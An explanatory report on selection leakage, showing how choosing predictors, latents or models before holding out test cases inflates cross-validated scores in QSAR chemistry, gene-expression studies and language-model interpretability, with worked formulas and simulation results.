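# Choosing predictors before or after holding out test data: how selection leakage inflates validation scores in chemistry, gene expression and AI interpretability

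## What does it mean to hold out test cases before or after choosing predictors?

Selection leakage is the rise in a model's test score that occurs when the test cases influence the choice of predictors, layers or models. A predictor is any measured quantity that a model may use, such as a patient's blood pressure or a molecule's weight. Leakage occurs when researchers measure far more quantities than they have cases, pick the few that track the outcome best, and only then set cases aside for testing. Chemists have found it in models that predict a compound's toxicity from its structure, and cancer researchers have found it in models that diagnose tumours from gene activity. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models now also have to decide whether to choose predictors before or after setting test cases aside, sometimes with more than a hundred thousand candidates.

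### Testing on cases that played no part in the model

A model usually predicts the cases it was fitted to better than it predicts new ones. Fitting adjusts the model to reduce its errors on those cases, and some of that adjustment matches chance features of the sample, such as a measurement error or an unusual patient. The course slides *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* distinguish training error (the average error on the cases used to fit the model) from test error (the average error on new observations), and note that training error can be far lower than test error. Anyone who plans to use the model needs to know the test error. A large separate test set would provide it, but small studies rarely have one.

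The simplest substitute is a single split. The researcher sets some cases aside at random, builds the model on the rest, and scores it on the cases set aside. In the notation of *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), slightly simplified, the estimate is

error = (1/m) × Σ loss(A(T), case i), summed over the m held-out cases,

where T is the set of training cases, A is the modelling procedure, and A(T) is the model that the procedure yields from T alone. Much depends on what counts as part of A. If A includes the choice of predictors, that choice has to rest on T alone as well.

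A single split wastes data because the held-out cases add nothing to the fit, and its result can vary widely depending on which cases are held out. Cross-validation averages the results of several splits. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher randomly divides the cases into k parts of about equal size, builds a model on all but one part, and predicts the part left out. The researcher repeats this for every part and averages the results. With 50 cases and k = 5, that means five models, each built on 40 cases and tested on 10. In leave-one-out cross-validation, k equals the number of cases, so 50 cases give 50 models, each built on 49 cases and tested on one. Leave-one-out is the most common form in chemistry, according to Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015), in *Beware of R2*. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression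 data*, describe the leave-one-out estimate as nearly unbiased but highly variable, and preferred ten folds for that reason. All these models serve only to produce the score. The researcher normally builds the final model by running the procedure once more on every case.

Three scores recur in this literature. The simplest for yes-or-no outcomes is the error rate, the share of held-out cases that the model misclassifies. It can make a poor model look good when one class is rare. If nine tumours in ten are benign, a model that always predicts "benign" has an error rate of only 10%. AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.5 and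 0.2. The positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

For outcomes on a scale, such as how strongly a compound inhibits an enzyme, chemists report q²:

q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a compound's measured value, ŷ is the value that cross-validation predicted for it while it was held out, and ȳ is the average of the measured values. The fraction compares the model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for every compound. For compounds with activities 2, 4 and 6, predictions of 3, 4 and 5 give q² = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Predictions of 6, 4 and 2 give 1 − 32/8 = −3, and the negative value means that predicting the average would have been more accurate. The range of activities also affects the score, which matters when comparing studies. Alexander and colleagues show two data sets with identical prediction errors in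 which R², the same formula without holding compounds out, rises from 0.49 to 0.79 because the second set covers a wider range.

### Why some fields have to choose

Chemists build quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict what a compound does from its structure. Their predictors are molecular descriptors, which *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* defines as numerical values that characterise a molecule's structural, physicochemical and topological properties. One free program, Mordred, calculates more than 1,800 of them. Gene-expression researchers get their predictors from DNA microarrays, which, according to *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis*, measure the expression of every gene in a cell's genome at the same time. In both fields, researchers can easily add another thousand predictors, but adding a case means testing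 another compound in the laboratory or obtaining tissue from another patient. According to Ambroise and McLachlan, a microarray study usually has 10 to 100 tissue samples and thousands of genes.

Some classical methods fail when there are more genes than samples. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard rule for telling two groups apart by a weighted sum of measurements, requires inverting a covariance matrix, which then has no inverse. Other methods can use every gene, but they also pick up noise from genes unrelated to the disease. As a classification rule uses more genes, its error on the training samples falls, but its error on new tissue eventually rises. Selection also has a practical motive, since a hospital would rather run a cheap, routine assay for a few molecules than a full array, as Sung, Wang and colleagues (2012) point out in *Molecular signatures from omics data*. Ridge regression,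 which shrinks all its coefficients towards zero, can handle more predictors than cases without selection, but most of these studies still select predictors.

Researchers can choose predictors with or without using the outcome. Sung and colleagues call selection supervised when it keeps, for instance, the 20% of predictors most strongly associated with the diagnosis, and unsupervised when it keeps the 20% that vary most from sample to sample, regardless of diagnosis. This report is concerned with supervised selection, because it uses the outcomes that the model will later have to predict.

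### The two orders

*Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* uses an example with 50 cases and 5,000 predictors. The researcher keeps the 100 predictors that correlate best with the outcome and fits an ordinary classifier to them. With leave-one-out as the test, the researcher can hold out each case either before or after choosing the 100 predictors.

| Naive order | Proper order |
|---|---|
| 1. Rank all 5,000 predictors by how well they track the outcome in all 50 cases. | 1. Hold out one case. |
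| 2. Keep the best 100. | 2. Rank all 5,000 predictors by how well they track the outcome in the other 49 cases. |
| 3. Hold out one case. | 3. Keep the best 100 on that ranking. |
| 4. Fit the model to the other 49 cases with the 100 predictors from step 2. | 4. Fit the model to the same 49 cases with those 100 predictors. |
| 5. Predict the held-out case. | 5. Predict the held-out case. |
| 6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every case and average the scores. | 6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for every case and average the scores. |

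The naive version uses the held-out case in step 1. Suppose 25 of the 50 cases are tumours and 25 are normal tissue. The ranking compares each gene's total expression in the tumours with its total in the normal samples. Case 17 is a tumour. A gene that is usually high in tumours moves up the ranking if it is also high in case 17, and down if it is low there. The reverse holds for a gene that is usually low in tumours. The selection of 100 genes is therefore biased towards genes whose readings in case 17 correctly indicate a tumour. Case 17's label still affects the model through this selection, even though step 3 removes the case. The procedure looks sound because the fit in step 4 does exclude case 17. In the proper version, the ranking for that round also leaves it out.

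The terms "naïve" and "proper" cross-validation come from chemistry. Majumdar, Basak and Grunwald (2013) use them in *Adapting the Interrelated Two-way Clustering method for Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship (QSAR) Modeling*, a study of whether 508 compounds cause mutations, and insist on removing each test compound from the data before reducing the number of descriptors. Hastie (2005), in slides on classifying tissue by gene expression, says to cross-validate the gene selection and the classifier together, and calls it wrong to start cross-validation after selecting the genes. The same rule applies to a single split into training and test data. *Common pitfalls*, a page in the manual of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, tells users to split their data before any preprocessing. Sung and colleagues concede that the difference "may seem subtle", but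 warn that the naive order can yield perfect scores even on data with randomly assigned case and control labels.

A single phrase in a methods section can sometimes show whether test cases were held out before or after the predictors were chosen. *On Two Novel Parameters for Validation of Predictive QSAR Models* describes leave-one-out as removing each compound and applying "the full modeling method" to the rest, which is the proper order if the full method includes selection. *Novel group-based QSAR and combinatorial design of CK-1δ inhibitors as neuroprotective agents* reports a q² calculated by removing each training compound and refitting the model "using the same descriptors". That is the naive order, assuming the descriptors had been chosen using all the training compounds, as they normally are. The study also scored its model on an external test set, so the q² was not its only evidence.

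In the proper order, with test cases held out before predictors are chosen, each round makes its own ranking, so the lists of predictors differ from round to round. With thousands of genes to choose from, Ambroise and McLachlan expect a round's list to share at most a few genes with the list from the full data. The score therefore applies to the whole procedure, including selection, and not to any particular set of 100 genes. In *Common Mistakes in Building QSAR Models*, Krstajić traces the confusion to two uses of cross-validation: model selection, which picks one option among several, and model assessment, which estimates how well the result will predict. He includes his own past failure to separate them among the mistakes, with a "mea culpa" beside a 2005 paper he co-authored. Alexander and colleagues make the same distinction by reserving the name "test set" for data used neither to fit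 the models nor to choose among them, and calling data used to compare models a "validation set". A study that must both tune and test on few cases can use nested cross-validation, which places one cross-validation loop inside another.

The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* says that samples must be left out before any selection or filtering, except for unsupervised screening, which does not use the outcomes. For example, a researcher may first keep the 1,000 predictors with the highest variance across all 50 samples. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) quotes this passage and disputes the exception, arguing that information can leak through the predictor values of the held-out cases even when their labels are not used.

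### The same step inside a language model

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, has its own names for these parts. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and its activations at a layer are the numbers it computes there for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some property from the activations, such as whether a prompt is in French. Individual activation numbers are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites the activations h as a much longer list z with only a few nonzero entries, then rebuilds h from that list as ĥ = b + Σ z_f d_f. Each entry z_f is the activation of one latent, d_f is that latent's direction, and b is a constant.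 The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as h (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). Researchers often assign a latent a meaning after reading the texts that activate it. Two interventions test whether a latent affects what the model writes. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model generates text (h becomes h + αd_f), and ablation sets the latent, or some other unit, to zero or to its average value.

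Choosing latents from labelled prompts closely resembles choosing genes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) runs a model on every prompt in a data set and passes the last token's activations through an SAE. It selects the latents whose average activations differ most between training prompts labelled 1 and those labelled 0, trains a probe on them, and computes the AUC on held-out prompts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead ranks latents by mutual information, which measures how much one learns about a text's class from whether the latent fires on it. It takes its test examples from each data set's official held-out split and drops test texts that also appear in the training data.

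In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a smaller version of the task. An agent had to find the single latent that best represents Portuguese among 131,072 latents at one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. It wrote Portuguese sentences and controls, such as Spanish translations and English remarks about Portugal, and measured how candidate latents responded. The latent chosen by the model Kimi K3 had an activation of 26.33 on a Portuguese sentence, 1.80 on the Spanish version and zero on the English sentences. Tan and colleagues then tested it on eight Portuguese sentences and twelve controls that the agents never had access to, and it reached an AUC of 1. This was the proper order, because the agent selected the latent using its own sentences and the twenty reserved sentences were used only for testing. If the agent had instead searched all 131,072 latents for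 the best AUC on those twenty sentences and reported the winner's score, it would have followed the naive order.

Majumdar and colleagues applied a selection method from gene expression research to chemistry, with compounds in place of tissue samples and descriptors in place of genes. The same substitution can be made for language models.

| | Chemistry | Gene expression | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
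| Case | Compound | Tissue sample | Prompt |
| Predictor | Molecular descriptor | Gene's expression level | Latent's activation |
| Outcome | Measured activity | Diagnosis | Behaviour label |

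## Why does choosing predictors first raise the score even when nothing is predictable?

With 50 cases and 5,000 candidate predictors, as in the example above, some candidates track the outcome closely by chance, and ranking the candidates on all 50 cases selects them. The inflation is easiest to calculate for null predictors, which have no real relation to the outcome, because any score better than guessing must come from leakage.

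### How large a chance correlation can get

A null predictor's true correlation with the outcome is 0, but in a sample of n cases the correlation r varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). With 50 cases, that is 1/7, or about 0.14, so only about one null predictor in thirty has a correlation of 0.3 or more in either direction.

Five thousand predictors give chance many more opportunities. The share of a normal distribution that lies more than t standard deviations above its mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among p independent predictors, the number beyond t is therefore of the order of p × e^(−t²/2), which drops to one when t = √(2 ln p). Dividing by √n turns standard deviations back into correlations:

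largest r ≈ √(2 ln p / n)

For p = 5,000 and n = 50, ln p is 8.52 and the formula gives √(17.03/50), or about 0.58.

That approximation is somewhat too high. For normally distributed data, r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²) follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which gives an exact answer. The median of the largest correlation, ignoring its sign, is the value that a single null predictor exceeds with a probability of about ln 2/5,000, or 0.00014. This probability corresponds to t = 4.14 with 48 degrees of freedom, and to r = 4.14/√(4.14² + 48), or about 0.51. The approximation is too high partly because the maximum approaches √(2 ln p) slowly, and partly because a correlation cannot exceed 1, which makes extreme values rarer.

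The largest chance correlation grows slowly with the number of candidates. A million null predictors would raise it only from 0.51 to about 0.64. Adding cases lowers it faster. With 200 cases, the best of 5,000 predictors reaches about 0.27. The researcher in this example keeps 100 predictors, and even the hundredth-best has a correlation of about 0.33, positive or negative. The 100 average about 0.37 in absolute value.

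### Why holding cases out afterwards does not remove it

Cross-validation normally exposes chance patterns because a pattern that exists only in the training cases fails in the held-out ones. But here the researcher chose each predictor because it tracked the outcome across all 50 cases, so the predictor also tends to track the outcome in any 40 of them and in the remaining 10. A rule that the model learns from the 40 therefore works on the 10 as well.

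A simple classifier shows how much cross-validation corrects and how much it leaves. Code tumours as y = +1 and normal samples as y = −1, in equal numbers, and rescale each predictor x to mean 0 and variance 1. Give predictor j the weight Σ y_i x_ij, which equals n × r_j. The classifier adds up the weighted predictors for a case and predicts a tumour if the total is positive. In naive leave-one-out, removing case i subtracts y_i x_ij from each weight but leaves the list of predictors alone. Now multiply each held-out case's total by its label, so that a positive result means a correct prediction. Averaged over all n cases, and ignoring small readjustments of the scale, this margin is

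average held-out margin = Σ (n r_j² − 1), summed over the kept predictors.

The −1 is the correction that leave-one-out makes for fitting the weights. For a null predictor chosen without looking at the outcome, n r² averages about 1, so the margin averages zero and the classifier does no better than chance. For the best 100 of 5,000 null predictors, n r² averages about 7, so each contributes about 6 to the margin. The total margin is about 600, with a standard deviation of about 175 from case to case, so a typical held-out case falls more than three standard deviations on the correct side. This is consistent with slides by Hastie, who used a similar classifier with 200 genes and remarked that when the labels are independent of gene expression, the true error is 50% but the wrongly cross-validated error is zero.

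### The textbook simulation

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the best-known demonstration in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, using the same numbers, with two equal classes and purely random predictors. They chose the predictors using all the cases, then cross-validated a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each held-out case the label of the most similar training case. The cross-validated error averaged 3% over 50 simulations, although the true error of any classifier on such data is 50%. They also drew 10 of the 50 cases at random, as five-fold cross-validation would, and correlated the 100 chosen predictors with the labels in those 10 alone. The correlations averaged about 0.28, but would have averaged about 0 if the predictors had been chosen without those 10 cases.

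The 3% is plausible on a rough calculation. With 100 unselected null predictors, the squared distance between two cases averages 200, whether or not they belong to the same class. With the best 100 of 5,000, it averages about 176 for two cases in the same class and 223 for two in opposite classes. Individual squared distances vary by about 25, so a case's nearest neighbour usually comes from its own class.

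The GitHub user devmacrile published a rerun of the textbook's simulation, got an average error of 8.7%, and wondered whether the difference from the textbook's figure was a mistake. The code trains the classifier on one fold of 10 cases and tests it on the other 40, whereas five-fold cross-validation does the reverse. With so few training cases, a test case has fewer potential neighbours of the right class, so we should expect more errors, though 8.7% is still far below 50%.

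Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2006) found almost the same inflation in a separate simulation with a different classifier and twice as many cases. In *Recursive SVM feature selection and sample classification for mass-spectrometry and microarray data*, they generated 100 cases with 1,000 random features and assigned them to two "fake-classes". They used a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and repeatedly discarded the features that contributed least. When they selected features before holding out test data, the cross-validated error fell as low as 2.5%. When they held out the test data first, the error stayed around 50% regardless of the selection method or classifier.

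### Searching costs more than the predictors it keeps

Statisticians have a general account of why a model looks better on data that helped to build it. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, defined optimism as the true error minus the apparent error, his name for the training error. He showed that the expected optimism depends on how strongly each case's outcome affects its own prediction. For squared error, the formula is

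expected optimism = (2/n) × Σ Cov(ŷ_i, y_i),

where ŷ_i is the model's prediction for case i, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the prediction would move with the outcome if one could draw the outcomes again. If a prediction ignores its own outcome, the covariance is zero and there is no optimism.

Efron's own example has no selection step. He fitted a two-parameter model to 100 field-goal attempts by a football kicker, predicting success or failure from distance, and it got 31% of them wrong. He estimated the optimism at only 1.2 percentage points, because there were 50 kicks per parameter. When he refitted the model to 20 randomly chosen kicks, the apparent error was 40% and the estimated optimism was 6.6 points.

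The same covariance defines a model's degrees of freedom, or effective number of parameters, as df = Σ Cov(ŷ_i, y_i)/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. An ordinary regression on k predictors fixed in advance has k degrees of freedom. If the researcher searches for the k best predictors, a change in one outcome can alter both the weights and the choice of predictors, which shifts towards those that fit the new value. This raises the covariance and therefore the degrees of freedom.

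Ryan Tibshirani (not Robert, the textbook's co-author) measured the extra degrees of freedom used by searching for predictors in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014). In one simulation with 20 cases and 10 predictors, he used best subset selection, which compares every possible combination of predictors. When it kept slightly fewer than three predictors on average, the fit used about nine degrees of freedom, almost as many as a regression on all ten. The lasso, a method that selects predictors while shrinking their weights towards zero, used only about one degree of freedom per predictor it kept. The lasso also searches, but on average its shrinkage exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search.

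Tibshirani calls the excess over the number of predictors kept the "search degrees of freedom". For p uncorrelated null predictors, with a rule that keeps every predictor whose estimated effect exceeds t standard deviations in either direction, his result reduces to

search degrees of freedom = 2p × t × φ(t),

where φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t. Suppose p = 100. A threshold of t = 1.645 keeps 10 predictors on average, and the formula gives about 34. The fit therefore uses about 44 degrees of freedom, although the finished model has only 10 weights. The search cost peaks at just under 50 when the rule keeps about 32 predictors, and falls to zero when it keeps all of them or none. Tibshirani found the position of the peak counterintuitive, since there are more possible subsets of 50 than of 32. His tentative explanation is that larger subsets also have a higher baseline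 cost, because every kept predictor uses one degree of freedom even without a search.

This result also explains the margin calculation. Tibshirani cites Ye (1998), which showed that the best k of a set of uncorrelated null predictors use as many degrees of freedom as the sum of the k largest squared standard normal draws. Since n r² behaves like one of these squared draws, the total is Σ n r_j². Naive leave-one-out subtracts 1 for each kept predictor, which leaves the search degrees of freedom. In this simple case, cross-validation after selection corrects fully for fitting the weights but not at all for the search.

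### Freedman's screening experiment

The problem also arises without cross-validation, in ordinary significance tests, as the statistician David Freedman showed in 1983. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, credit him with showing that completely unrelated variables often come out as "highly significant" when a study has about as many variables as data points. They describe his data as 100 rows and 51 columns of random numbers, with one column as the outcome and 50 as predictors. He selected predictors first, then fitted a second regression to the same rows using only those predictors. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) describes this as feeding the results of one statistical procedure into another on the same data.

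Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated. The first regression uses all 50 and explains about half the variation in the outcome (50/99), purely by chance. The overall F test allows for the number of predictors, so F is near 1, as it should be when nothing is predictable. Suppose the researcher then keeps only the predictors that are significant at the 25% level. About 12 or 13 pass by chance. They still explain about 37% of the variation, and F rises to about 4. With 12 predictors fixed in advance, an F that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand studies. The second F test is misleading because it allows for only the 12 or 13 predictors that were kept, although the researcher searched through 50.

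### What makes the inflation larger or smaller

For null predictors, the simple classifier above gives a formula for the accuracy that naive leave-one-out will report:

accuracy ≈ Φ(√(k/n) × (m − 1)/√m)

Here n is the number of cases, k the number of predictors kept, m the average of n r² among those kept, and Φ the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The number of candidates, p, enters through m, because selecting from a larger pool yields predictors with higher r² by chance. The true accuracy is 50% in every row of this table.

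| Cases | Candidates | Kept | Accuracy from naive leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 100 | over 99% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 100 | 85% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 200 | 100 | 61% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 100 | 92% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 1 | 56% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 10 | 67% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 96% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

The inflation falls slowly as cases are added and rises slowly as candidate predictors are added. The number of predictors kept has a large effect because the classifier adds up many small chance associations with the outcome. With 500 cases, a single null predictor chosen from 5,000 barely beats guessing, but 100 chosen the same way together look like a useful diagnostic test. Keeping all 5,000 removes the inflation because nothing has been selected.

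*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) shows the same pattern in simulations with standard software. The simulations started with 50 random features and varied the number of cases from 20 to 1,000. The simpler of two methods kept the 10 features whose averages differed most between the classes, then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Naive cross-validation gave accuracies well above 50% in small samples, and the bias was still visible with 1,000 cases. The formula above, for a slightly different classifier, gives 65% with 100 cases and 55% with 1,000. With the sample fixed at 100 cases, naive accuracy rose as the number of features increased from 20 to 200. It rose more for the method that judged features in combination than for the simpler method, which ranked them individually, presumably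 because there are more combinations that can separate the classes by chance.

When candidate predictors are correlated, the search usually covers fewer independent options than there are columns. If 5,000 genes form 50 groups, each containing 100 near-copies of one gene, the best correlation in a sample of 50 cases is the best of about 50 independent tries, typically 0.35 instead of 0.51. The top 100 genes are then near-copies of one another and work as a single predictor, so naive accuracy is about 62% instead of over 99%. Real groups are looser, and moderate correlation leaves much of the overfitting from the search in place. In Tibshirani's simulation in which fewer than three predictors used nine degrees of freedom, the candidates formed two blocks with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 inside each block.

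A strong real predictor gains little from leakage because the researcher would choose it anyway. If a gene's true correlation with the diagnosis is 0.7, it will almost always clear the cut-off of 0.33 in the 50-case example, whichever case is held out. The naive and proper orders then both select it, and its contribution to the score is fair. In one of Tibshirani's calculations, 10 of 100 predictors were very strong. When the rule kept 10 predictors on average, the search added practically no degrees of freedom, since it found the same 10 every time. When the rule kept only five, the search added more than 30, because many sets of five were almost equally good and the choice among them depended on noise. With 10 weak predictors, the curve was almost the same as with none. So real signal prevents inflation only if it is strong enough to determine which predictors are chosen, and only if noise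 predictors do not fill the remaining places on the list.

Vabalas and colleagues tested an intermediate case by giving 10 of the 50 features a real but modest difference between the classes, half a standard deviation each. With nested cross-validation, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with around 700 cases. Naive cross-validation gave significantly higher accuracies, and with fewer than 60 cases it often reported perfect classification. A researcher who saw only the naive scores would have concluded that the small studies had found better predictors than the large ones.

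### Choosing predictors and choosing among finished models

Selection leakage also occurs when a researcher builds several models properly, compares their test scores and reports the best one. Each score may be an unbiased estimate for its own model, but the highest is partly due to luck on those test cases. Suppose 20 models guess at random, independently of one another, on the same 50 test cases. Each accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will typically score about 63%, well above the true accuracy of 50%. This error is still much smaller than the one in the textbook simulation, because choosing the best finished model benefits only from that model's luck, whereas naive predictor selection combines chance correlations from 100 predictors in one model.

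Choosing predictors after holding out the test data removes the selection bias from each model's score, but picking the best of several scores adds a second bias that needs its own correction. McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, separated the two effects in a study of 78 breast cancers. The estimated error of their eight-gene model was 15% when the genes were chosen before holding out test data and 29% when they were chosen after. But they had tried 14 different numbers of genes, and eight was among the best. Nested cross-validation, which also repeated the choice of number, raised the estimate to 37%. Luck could account for most of that last increase. With 78 cases and a true error of 37%, the best of 14 independent estimates would average about 28%. Estimates from overlapping sets of genes would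 vary less, so the best of them would average somewhat higher.

Tuning a model's settings is another choice among models. Vabalas and colleagues compared it with feature selection on random data. Selecting features on all the data gave accuracy significantly above 50% at every sample size, even when they tuned properly. When they instead tuned on all the data and selected features properly, the logistic regression exceeded chance at 2% of sample sizes, fewer than expected from random variation. The support vector machine, whose settings allow a much more flexible boundary between the classes, exceeded it at 56%. Vabalas and colleagues caution that their models relied heavily on selection, cutting 50 features to 10, and that tuning could matter more in models that select less.

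When the finished model is a single predictor with no fitted weights, choosing the predictor is the same as choosing the model. An example is a search for the one latent that best separates two sets of prompts. The inflation then depends on how many candidates the researcher scored on the test cases and how many test cases there were.

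## How much did the order matter in small-sample chemistry?

In the chemistry studies that allow a comparison, choosing descriptors before holding out compounds made a model's squared prediction error look between a third and two-thirds smaller than it was. Majumdar and colleagues held out compounds first in their study of 508 compounds but reported no score for the reverse order, so their results cannot show how much the order mattered. Better evidence comes from chemists who searched a small sample for the best descriptors and then tested the chosen model on compounds not used in the search.

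### From a molecule's structure to a prediction

A structure–activity model starts from a drawing of the molecule. *Applications of Multidimensional Space of Mathematical Molecular Descriptors* (Basak, Majumdar and Lungu, 2021) treats the drawing as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and calculates numbers called descriptors from it. The chemist Harry Wiener proposed the first one. His index adds up the number of bonds separating each pair of atoms, usually ignoring hydrogen. Acetamide has a central carbon bonded to another carbon, an oxygen and a nitrogen. Three pairs of atoms are one bond apart and three are two bonds apart, so its Wiener index is 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 9.

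Isobutane, a fuel gas, has a central carbon bonded to three other carbons, and its index is also 9, although the two substances behave very differently. The Wiener index is a topostructural descriptor, so it doesn't depend on which elements the atoms are. Topochemical descriptors also depend on the types of atom and bond. Other descriptors measure the molecule's three-dimensional shape or the energies of its electrons, or count atom pairs, such as a nitrogen and an oxygen a certain distance apart. Many descriptors belong to families whose members differ only in a setting, such as the length of path they count, so they are often strongly correlated.

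The chemist then fits a formula that predicts a property from the descriptors, assuming that similar structures usually have similar properties. This approach is attractive because it costs less than testing. The US inventory of industrial chemicals lists about 86,000 substances, far more than anyone can test for every kind of harm, but a computer can calculate descriptors for any structure, including one that nobody has made.

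### The study of 508 compounds

Majumdar and colleagues took their compounds from a handbook of carcinogens. In the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, 256 were mutagenic and 252 were not. The researchers calculated 2,525 descriptors, about 2,200 of them atom pairs, and narrowed them down with interrelated two-way clustering, a method from gene-expression research. The idea is that once only the important descriptors are left, each kind of descriptor should divide the compounds into the same two clusters.

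They divided the compounds into two clusters three times, using the topostructural descriptors, then the topochemical ones, then the atom pairs. The three divisions give eight possible combinations of cluster membership, which form four opposite pairs whose two sides differ in every division. For each pair, the method measures how closely every descriptor follows a pattern of zeros on one side and ones on the other. It keeps the best third, and does the same with the pattern reversed. This produces four lists of descriptors, and the method keeps the one with the lowest leave-one-out error. Further rounds shorten that list until one pair contains 90% of the compounds or fewer than about 100 descriptors remain.

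Majumdar and colleagues then fitted a ridge regression to the surviving descriptors, with weights

b = (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the descriptor values, y holds the outcomes (1 for a mutagen, 0 for a non-mutagen, then rescaled), and I is the identity matrix. A larger k shrinks the weights further towards zero, which steadies the fit when descriptors are correlated. They classed a compound as a mutagen if its predicted value exceeded 0.5. They tested the thinned model in the proper order, repeating both the thinning and the choice of k for each held-out compound.

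| Descriptors | Thinned | Number in model | Correct | Mutagens correct | Non-mutagens correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topostructural and topochemical | No | 298 | 76.97% | 83.98% | 69.84% |
| The same, plus three-dimensional and quantum-chemical | No | 307 | 77.17% | 84.38% | 69.84% |
| Topostructural, topochemical and atom pairs | Yes | 203 | 78.35% | 84.38% | 72.22% |

These percentages correspond to 391, 392 and 398 compounds. The thinned model beat the 307-descriptor model by six compounds, all of them non-mutagens. A score of 78% on 508 compounds has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, or nine compounds. Testing both models on the same compounds removes some of that noise, but a six-compound lead could still easily be luck unless the models agreed on nearly all the other compounds.

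The gain may not come from thinning either, because the thinned model was also the only one with atom pairs. *Two QSAR Paradigms* (Basak and Majumdar, 2015) later applied the same clustering method to the 298 topostructural and topochemical descriptors alone. Accuracy on the 508 compounds fell from 76.97% to 73.23%, which is 19 fewer compounds classified correctly. On a separate set of 95 closely related amines, the number classified correctly rose from 80 to 85. The atom pairs may well account for the small improvement in the 2013 study.

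A naive score could in principle have been far too high. Suppose that all 2,525 descriptors were independent of one another and unrelated to mutagenicity, and that the researchers had kept the 203 that best tracked mutagenicity across all 508 compounds. The formula for the simple classifier in the previous section then gives a naive accuracy of about 86%, higher than any real score in the table. The actual inflation would probably have been much smaller, because many of the descriptors overlap and because Majumdar and colleagues describe their method as unsupervised, which would mean that they didn't use mutagenicity to choose descriptors. But the step that compares the four lists predicts the "class" of each held-out compound, and it is unclear whether that means its cluster or its test result.

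The researchers also appear to have used the held-out predictions to decide when to stop thinning. After the first round, the largest opposite pair contained 89% of the compounds, just short of the threshold. The second round passed the threshold, so under the method's rule they should have used the shorter list from that round. But the predictions became significantly worse, and they went back to the first round's list. The 78.35% is therefore the better of two scores. Choosing the better of two models usually inflates the score only slightly, but here the winning margin was just six compounds.

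### Searching the Selwood data

Chemists had known for decades that a search through many descriptors can find chance correlations. Topliss and Costello wrote about the problem in a 1972 paper, which Kubinyi's *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models* cites as an early criticism of using too many parameters. Kubinyi thinks thousands of meaningless correlations have been published anyway. To see what a search can do, he used the Selwood data, a standard test for selection methods. The data cover 31 relatives of the antibiotic antimycin, tested against parasitic worms, and include 53 candidate descriptors. There are 317,682 possible models with up to four descriptors, few enough for a computer to fit them all.

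Kubinyi ranked the models by F, which compares the variation a model explains with the variation it leaves unexplained, allowing for the number of descriptors. The best model had three descriptors, an F of 23.27 and a q² of 0.65. To test whether chance could do as well, he shuffled the activities among the compounds 1,000 times, which breaks any real link to structure. When he refitted the model with the same three descriptors after each shuffle, 99% of the F values were below 9.9. He calls this test inappropriate because only the original model had been selected by a search. When he repeated the whole search after each shuffle, the 99% limit rose to 16.0. In variants that used random numbers, it was as high as 21.2.

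The real model still exceeded that limit, so it probably reflects a genuine relationship. Even so, the models selected by such searches did not predict well. In each of 1,000 runs, Kubinyi drew 21 of the 31 compounds at random, searched all 317,682 models for the one with the best F, and used it to predict the other 10 compounds. Each selected model's q² was naive, because the search had already used all 21 training compounds before leave-one-out began.

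About 75% of the winners had a q² above 0.6. Only 1.6% had an R² above 0.6 on the 10 held-out compounds, and about 44% predicted them better than guessing an average value would have. Kubinyi also reports that 56 winners in 1,000 exceeded 0.6 on both measures, which is not fully consistent with the 1.6% figure but is still under 6%.

With only ten test compounds, the measured error is noisy. If prediction errors are normally distributed, a mean squared error estimated from m compounds has a relative standard deviation of √(2/m), which is 45% for m = 10. Noise alone cannot explain Kubinyi's result, though. If the selected models could predict new compounds with an R² of about 0.6, roughly half should have scored above 0.6 on the held-out compounds, but only about one in sixty did.

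### Naive and true q²

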